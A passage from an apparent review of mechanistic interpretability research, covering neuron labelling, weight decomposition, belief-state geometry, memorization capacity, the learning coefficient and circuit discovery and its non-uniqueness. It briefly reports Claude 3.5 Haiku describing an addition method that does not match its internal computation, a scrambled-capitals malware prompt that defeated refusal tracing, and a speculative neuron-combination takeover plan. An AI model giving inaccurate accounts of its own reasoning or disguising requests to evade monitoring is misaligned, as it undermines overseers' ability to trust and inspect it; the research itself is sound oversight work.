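In the 2023 test, GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron was active and wrote an explanation of what activated it. A second model then used only the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The score was based on the correlation between the guessed and real activations, and a neuron passed if it scored above 0.7. A neuron could fail because it had no clear meaning, because GPT-4 missed the meaning, or because the second model was bad at predicting activations from an explanation.

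The new estimate instead depends on judging, with much better AI tools, whether a neuron's activations have one main theme. A neuron that fires on either legal contracts or rhubarb could pass the 2023 test if the explanation mentioned both, but it would fail the new one. A neuron with one clear theme could fail the 2023 test because the strength of its activations varies in ways a short description doesn't capture. The jump from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and an easier, or at least different, question, and nobody has published the 2023 score for the new explanations. The same is true of the jump to 90%, which also involves a newer and larger model.

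### Tests of the claim, and objections

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, gives stronger quantitative evidence for part of the argument. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role with far more effect than the others.

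They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behavior. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. That is a good result for a short English description, but it applies to strong activations and leaves about a quarter of that damage unrepaired.

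In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so this result depends on how well the lens works for concepts without a token of their own.

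Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. The later experiments answer some of this criticism, but they don't settle where one job ends and another begins. Calling "iy" and "do it yourself" one job makes sense as an account of how the neuron developed, but anyone monitoring the model would still have to know about both.

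Scale is a separate problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read 286,000 labels for every token, even if each label were perfect, so another method is needed to find which neurons matter and how they combine. The companion's 7.8% also leaves out an expert that is always switched on. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

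Nanda worries most about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times reports the argument that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Describing each neuron separately would miss this. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is supposed to reveal surprising behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not hold in those situations, and weak activations that barely affect average loss might matter for a rare but dangerous prompt.

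The evidence so far supports starting with neurons, since they take no extra work to obtain, are the same for every researcher, and are exactly what the model computes with, but it doesn't support concluding that a complete set of neuron labels would reveal everything a model can do.

### Decomposing the weights

Neurons and dictionary entries both describe activations. Another approach is to split the weights themselves into simple pieces, each of which does one job. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire published a method of this kind in June 2025, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

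W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads one direction of its input, v, and writes one direction of its output, u. A small network predicts each term's importance for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each term by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A term with an importance of 0.2 could be cut by up to 80%, and one with an importance of 0 could be removed entirely. A penalty on total importance makes the method use as few terms as possible for each input.

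The pieces must add up to the original weights, so the method leaves almost nothing unexplained, whereas a sparse autoencoder always leaves out part of the activation. Requiring the output to stay nearly the same under many random combinations of cuts also guards against judging a piece unimportant only because another piece can compensate for it. But the researcher still chooses the strength of the penalty, and the pieces may depend on that choice much as dictionary entries do. The 2025 experiments used small networks whose workings were already known. The group turned to language models in May 2026 with *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

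### Training models with few connections

Developers could make a model easier to analyze by changing how they train it. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers have fewer paths through the network to trace.

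One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, one neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. On average, such simple tasks needed about one-sixteenth as many parts as in ordinary models with a similar loss.

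These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A dense model may also match quotation marks differently from a sparse one. The researchers tried to connect the two kinds of model by training maps between the activations of a sparse model and an existing dense one, but these maps can introduce errors, as the maps in causal abstraction do.

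## Predicting internal structure before measuring it

With the methods described so far, researchers start with a trained model and try to explain its internals. They can also use the training data or geometry to derive what the activations or weights should look like before measuring them. A match is strong evidence if the prediction could easily have failed. A curve with several adjustable constants can usually be fitted to existing measurements, so a good fit is much weaker evidence.

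### Tracking a hidden process

Consider a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the process is. The best they can do is keep a probability for each position and update it after every token. These probabilities are called the belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues proposed that a transformer trained on such data will represent the belief state in its activations.

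The update is Bayes' rule. If η is the row of current probabilities and x is the new token, then

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process in state i prints x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose the reader starts with equal probabilities and the first token is 1:

| What the process was about to print | Belief before | Chance of printing 1 | Product | What comes next |
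|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Random bit |
| Random bit | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

The products sum to 1/2. Dividing by this gives a probability of 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that 0 does. If the second token is 0, the same calculation leaves two equally likely possibilities, that the process is about to print 0 or about to print 1.

After "10", the next token is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after "01", because the random bit must come next. But the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for the token after next, which is certain to be 0 after "01" but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "10".

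A recurrent network can't look back at earlier tokens, so it has to store this difference to predict as well as possible. For transformers, which can look back, the claim is a hypothesis and not a theorem.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, for which the possible belief states form a fractal. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. This also happened when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the middle of the triangle.

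The fractal can't show that the model tracks more than next-token probabilities, because for Mess3 the belief states and those probabilities are linear functions of each other. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*.

A second process, which outputs two random bits and then their parity, gives a better test because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The opposite result would have been strong evidence against the theory. However, the shape appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers.

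The theory predicts the shape but doesn't imply that a linear map can recover it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the parity process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

Later work derived more specific predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) works out how attention restricts a transformer's belief updates. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data with several independent hidden variables and compares two possible geometries, one joint belief state or a separate belief state for each variable. With five variables that each take three values, the joint state needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the separate states need 5 × 2 = 10 in total. The transformers learned separate representations in perpendicular subspaces, even when they had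 room for the joint one.

### Belief states beyond synthetic data

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models with up to nine billion parameters. Without training the models further, they gave each one 20,000 letters from a hidden process, and repeated this for 40 processes. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

These high scores are partly misleading, because activations from simpler sequences, in which each token depended at most on the one before, also gave surprisingly high scores for three of the four families of processes. The gap in scores between the full and simplified sequences is better evidence, because it tended to be larger where the theory predicted it would be.

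They also replaced the belief state in the activations at the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those implied by the new belief state, while inserting a random one did not. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the intervention also changed the next-token information in the activations, and the model might use only that.

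These tests use real models, but their data are strings of random-looking letters rather than language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) came closer to real language by having a language model write ordinary-looking text while steering it along one of eight sparse-autoencoder directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before the steering switched to one of its two neighbours. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text tracked the correct belief state with an R² of 0.49.

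A control model, trained on text that used the same eight directions but could switch between them in any order, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the active direction, and only 0.08 from the ring order. This advantage vanished when Jerpelea looked only at the text before each document's first switch, as the theory predicts, because the ring order is no help until a switch occurs. The average activations for the eight directions also fitted a ring in the correct order better than in any of the 2,519 other orders.

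The evidence for natural text is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of dictionary entries whose combined activity fills a triangle or tetrahedron. In five of 13 candidate groups, but none of the three random control groups, the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single entry did in at least one of two tests.

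The most promising group seems to distinguish first, second and third person, and it scored highest when Levinson used it to steer the model. But most of the other candidates scored no better than the random groups. Nobody knows the correct belief states for ordinary text, so the shapes can't be checked against them.

### Deriving a scaling law from overlapping features

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power law with model size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains this with the toy model of superposition, varying its number of dimensions, m.

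If the features can't overlap, the network keeps the m most common ones and drops the rest. The loss then depends on how often the dropped features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, the loss falls like 1/m^(α−1), so the exponent depends on the data.

If the features overlap, the network can keep them all, but the interference between them adds their squared overlaps to the loss. For N directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least

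(N − m) / (m(N − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when N is much larger than m. For five features in two dimensions, the formula gives 3/8 = 0.375, which is exactly the average for the regular pentagon. For 50,000 features, it gives 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the interference, and the loss with it, unless the feature frequencies are very uneven.

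The two cases make clearly different predictions for language. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so the exponent should be near 0 without overlap and near 1 with it. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with the formula

loss = C/mᵃ + constant,

and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. The published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives 0.88 ± 0.06 when converted from parameters to width. An exponent of 0.2, say, would have been a serious problem for the theory.

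This is a good result for such a simple theory, but it explains a trend researchers already knew about. The theory supplies the exponent, while C and the constant come from the fit. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they don't derive this. Training models of different widths at the same depth would be a cleaner test.

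Liu and colleagues also found that the squared overlaps in the models' output matrices fall roughly as 1/m. This is weaker evidence, because random directions would also produce that pattern. Their rule for very uneven frequencies, an exponent of 2(α − 1) when that value exceeds 1, comes partly from experiments with the toy model. They explain the two extremes but can't derive where the transition between them occurs.

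### How many bits a parameter stores

A 16-bit parameter can't store more than 16 bits of information. Researchers have to measure how much of this capacity a trained model uses. Ordinary text is a poor test because a model can predict much of it from general patterns without memorising it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style transformers on random tokens. Each token was a random choice from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. After training, they added up −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to each correct token. This sum is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model, and the reduction from the original total is the amount the model has memorised.

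They then increased the amount of data until the memorised total stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 3.65 bits per parameter. 100,000 sequences contain 70.4 million bits, so this model would leave at least 45.3 million of them unmemorised.

The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit training and 3.83 with 32-bit training. The paper's headline figure is 3.6. These figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could store, because training may not find the best weights.

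At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters stores 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. The same parameters take up 2,000 megabytes as a 16-bit file. The 450-megabyte estimate assumes that the rate, measured on models with at most 20 million parameters, still holds at a billion.

Other experiments give quite different rates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on made-up biographies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and another family of transformers.

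| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Megabytes per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 |
| Made-up biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 |
| Made-up biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 125 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 98 |

The rate therefore depends on the data, the architecture and the amount of training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between knowledge and parameter count to estimate the size of closed models. An estimate based on a single rate from the table could be wrong by a factor of several, unless the method is first calibrated on models of known size.

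Capacity is also of little use for predicting skills. Storing all 81 million products of two four-digit numbers as unrelated facts would take up to 27 bits each, or about 600 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, but a procedure for multiplication could take far fewer.

Morris and colleagues used the measured 3.6 figure to predict how well one can tell from a passage's loss whether the passage was in the training data. This gets harder as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity. They fitted a curve with three constants to results from small models, then used it to choose dataset sizes that should give particular F1 scores on two larger models. On this task, an F1 score of 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

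| Predicted score | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| 75 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| 95 | 98.0 | 95.9 |

Only two of the six predictions are within 1.5 points, although the paper describes them as generally that close. The curve still matches the overall pattern at up to 1.56 billion parameters. That is a real success for a prediction made in advance, which would have been refuted if scores had stayed at 95 as the dataset grew.

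### The local learning coefficient

Many nearby settings of a network's weights can give almost the same loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of these settings shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. Near a minimum, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

The table compares three possible losses for a network with two weights, each between −1 and 1. The minimum is at (0, 0), where the loss is zero.

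| Loss | Area with loss below 0.01 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | Area shrinks by a factor of | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 100 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0.371 | 0.0371 | 10 | 1/2 |

If every weight matters as in the first row, λ is half the number of weights. Weights that do nothing, or that matter only when they change a lot, make λ smaller, so it can be used to measure the model's effective complexity. Unlike sharpness, λ doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, so multiplying the first loss by 100 leaves λ at 1.

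The measure comes from singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which each region of weights has a probability that depends on the data. After n examples, the most probable region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.30 and a learning coefficient λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 50. Most of the posterior probability lies in the simpler region until the number of training examples n reaches about 43,000, and then in the more accurate one. Learning should therefore happen in stages, with sudden changes in λ between them. This theory describes Bayesian learning, but language models learn by gradient descent, so applying it to them relies on an analogy.

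Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the idea on a two-layer language model with about three million parameters and no MLPs. They estimated λ throughout training by taking small, noisy steps away from the current weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They then used the plateaus in λ to divide training into stages:

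| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, using information about position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which predict whatever followed the current token earlier |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The λ estimate picked out these stages without using any information about attention heads or phrases, which is impressive. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for internal changes after they had drawn the boundaries, and a model in training changes in so many ways that some match was likely. They also didn't count the last stage against the theory, since their measurements could have missed a change. Induction heads forming while λ stayed flat would have been clearer evidence against the theory.

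The estimate of λ also fell during the third stage, although the loss kept improving. In the usual account, each new stage has a lower loss but a higher λ. A fall in λ doesn't contradict the formula, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first used interventions to find the circuit that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets, so they did not have to search for it afterwards. They then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

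When a component's effect on the task changed, the steepness of the loss around its weights tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, and steepness is a different quantity from λ. A count of how many directions the data constrain, which is closer to λ, also followed the changes across components in general, but it didn't follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

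Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating λ fails in a model of this size. The random steps moved each weight by several times its magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the steps enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended only on the restriction. The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a small model therefore don't yet have a reliable counterpart at a billion parameters.

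## Reconstructing a computation and checking the account

Ablation and patching can show that a head or neuron matters, but a full explanation also covers how the parts work together. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues gave an unusually complete account of the circuit a one-layer transformer uses to add numbers modulo 113.

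Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. The network treats numbers as angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, which makes 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees. That is the position of 2. The network stores sines and cosines of the angles and combines them using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

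There are only 113² = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check the account on all of them. They can't do this for most of what a language model does, so they look for a circuit using some prompts and test it on others.

### Finding a circuit

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the behaviour, a set of prompts that show it, and a metric such as the logit difference.
2. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge joins two nodes if one can read the other's output from the residual stream.
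3. Score each node or edge by how much patching it changes the metric.
4. Remove the ones with low scores.
5. Work out what each remaining part does.
6. Test the account on new prompts.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. That is too many to try every subset, so the search needs shortcuts. ACDC, a 2023 method, tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. This takes a lot of compute, and Barez and colleagues note that the result depends on the order of removal and the threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster, but it shares the weaknesses of other gradient-based estimates.

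For the last step, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits, and tests the result on 200 other prompts. Most methods instead average the scores over all prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging assumes, without testing, that the model handles every prompt the same way.

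Suppose the model relies on edge A for half the prompts and edge B for the other half, and each edge has an effect of 0.8 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. Each edge's average effect is then 0.4. If the threshold is 0.45, the search removes both and keeps an edge with an effect of 0.5 on every prompt, so the resulting circuit lacks the most important edge for every prompt.

### A stand-in for the model

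Whole attention heads and MLPs each serve too many functions for a circuit built from them to explain a calculation in detail. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead built circuits from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to approximate the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

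Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a stand-in for the whole model. For an 18-layer test model, the best stand-in predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the stand-in by adding an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and by freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run.

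The error terms guarantee that the corrected stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way.

Freezing makes the direct effects between features linear. If feature s has activation aₛ and its fixed weight to feature t is wₛₜ, the edge from s to t has strength aₛwₛₜ, and the edges into t add up to its total input. For example, if a feature gets 2 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from an error term, its total input is 4, and the one eighth that comes from the error term is unexplained. An attribution graph shows all these edges for one prompt, traced back from the output token. The graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it and group similar features by hand.

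### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph shows the model working out the rough size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths:

| Path | Features for the two numbers | Features that combine them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Near 36, near 60 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
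| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

It takes both paths to get the answer. If the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The combining features work like entries in an addition table. The model needs an intermediate step because no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its weighted sums for these two additions have the same total as its weighted sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers appear in both pairs. The feature must therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither equals 5.

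Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of chosen groups of features in the real model. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and the answer changed to 98. Reversing the rough-size features for the inputs disrupted the rough-size path but not the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

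The answer of 98 is weaker evidence than it looks. It fits the graph if the model is now adding 9 and 9, but the method taught in schools would also give 98 for 39 + 59. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would give. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. A sharper test would replace the last-digit features with those for 1 + 2, which has no carry. The school method would then give 83, while the two-path account predicts 93.

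Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so the method the model described doesn't match what the researchers found inside it.

They also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in text that wasn't an arithmetic prompt. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, which is the sum of the volume number, ending in 6, and the year before the journal's first volume, ending in 9. Swapping it for the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The account therefore predicted the model's behaviour on text very different from the prompt it was based on, which is a much harder test than another two-digit sum.

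Addition is also an unusually easy case, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 and researchers can plot a feature's activation on all of them. They couldn't check a feature for refusing harmful requests this completely. Even with addition, when Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from ordinary text alone, they thought a feature that detects 6 + 9 detected any sum ending in 5.

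### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those show only a small part of what the model does.

The frozen attention weights are one cause of failure. When the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" leads the model to predict "Sally", the graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why a head attended there, which is the interesting part. Similarly, in multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking B as correct without showing how the model identified it as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns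 to the graphs.

Error terms cause other failures because the graph doesn't show where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues tried a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. Prompts that try to hide something are often unlike the transcoder's training data, so the method may work worst on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

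The stand-in can also be wrong where the errors are small. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the stand-in and in the real model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. In their case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look more accurate than they are.

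### Faithful, complete and minimal

A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. (The word is also used for the stronger requirement that the circuit match the model's computation.) A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

Suppose heads A and B can each supply the right name, and head C does nothing useful. The table shows whether the model still answers correctly in each test.

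| Circuit | Circuit alone | Everything else alone | Circuit without A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Faithful and minimal, but incomplete |
| A and B | Yes | No | Yes | Faithful and complete, but not minimal |
| A, B and C | Yes | No | Yes | Faithful and complete, but not minimal |

Someone who knew only the first circuit would wrongly expect the model to lose the ability without A. A less strict test of minimality counts a part as necessary if removing it does damage after certain other parts have been removed. A and B pass this test because removing either does damage when the other is missing, while C still fails.

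In practice, researchers have to trade these properties off. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, pruning from 236 nodes to 27 reduced the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. That score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts still in the graph.

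The scores also depend on which edges the researcher keeps. Suppose a search selects the edge from head A to head F, but none of A's edges to 50 other components. Many studies keep all 51 edges when they test the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit may therefore seem faithful because of connections that the search rejected.

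### Many accounts that pass the same tests

A perfect score would be conclusive if only one circuit could get it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

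They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, as in causal abstraction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could hold their variables. Counting only mappings that weren't part of a larger one, they found 159 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the tests couldn't determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

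The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. That gives some hope for language models, which have to learn a great deal, but Méloux and colleagues couldn't count explanations in models that large.

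In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gets every answer right when all edges outside it are set to zero. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

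Both circuits also seem complete, since removing either one leaves a model that scores about 46%, and guessing between two names would give 50%. But removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place. Either the few shared edges are crucial or the remaining edges interfere with each other. If they interfere, the usual test of completeness can miss an alternative circuit that works.

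Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation. They may be right, but choosing which of 32,491 edges to keep is a kind of training, and it could build a working circuit from parts that the intact model uses differently.

Circuits can also have different edges without working differently. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. Across five models, they found 75 circuits, whose edges varied with word frequency. But a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules, which shows that they were able to detect one.

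### How much depends on the analyst's choices

In August 2026, Mahale measured how much a conclusion about a circuit depends on the search settings. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same description. The study covers GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and the pass marks before running it.

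The settings were the scoring method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. All the options came from published code. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim, which was a short statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the circuit was spread.

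The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. Mahale's loosest standard for filing required 80% of the settings to agree. The choice of metric had the most influence, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed after it was standardised.

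The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 edges to 10,000. About 18% of pairs combine a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair can share at most 0.1% of its edges, even if the large circuit contains all of the small one.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, versus 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search therefore finds something real about the model. Without the size control, the statements from random circuits differed less often than those from the search, because every large random circuit includes components from all parts of the model and so produces the same statement.

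Mahale also found that the circuits rarely agreed more than chance would predict on which prompts they got right, and took this as evidence against Makou and colleagues' view that different-looking circuits do the same thing. That conclusion is doubtful because the smallest circuits got only about 51% of prompts right, no better than guessing between two names, and a third of the claims came from circuits with 10 edges. An analyst who checked for faithfulness would throw those out. That would solve only part of the problem, since the statements still differed in more than half of pairs among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges.

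The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m but hadn't done so when the paper came out, so nobody knows whether the figure would be higher or lower in a large model.

### Does an account have to be unique?

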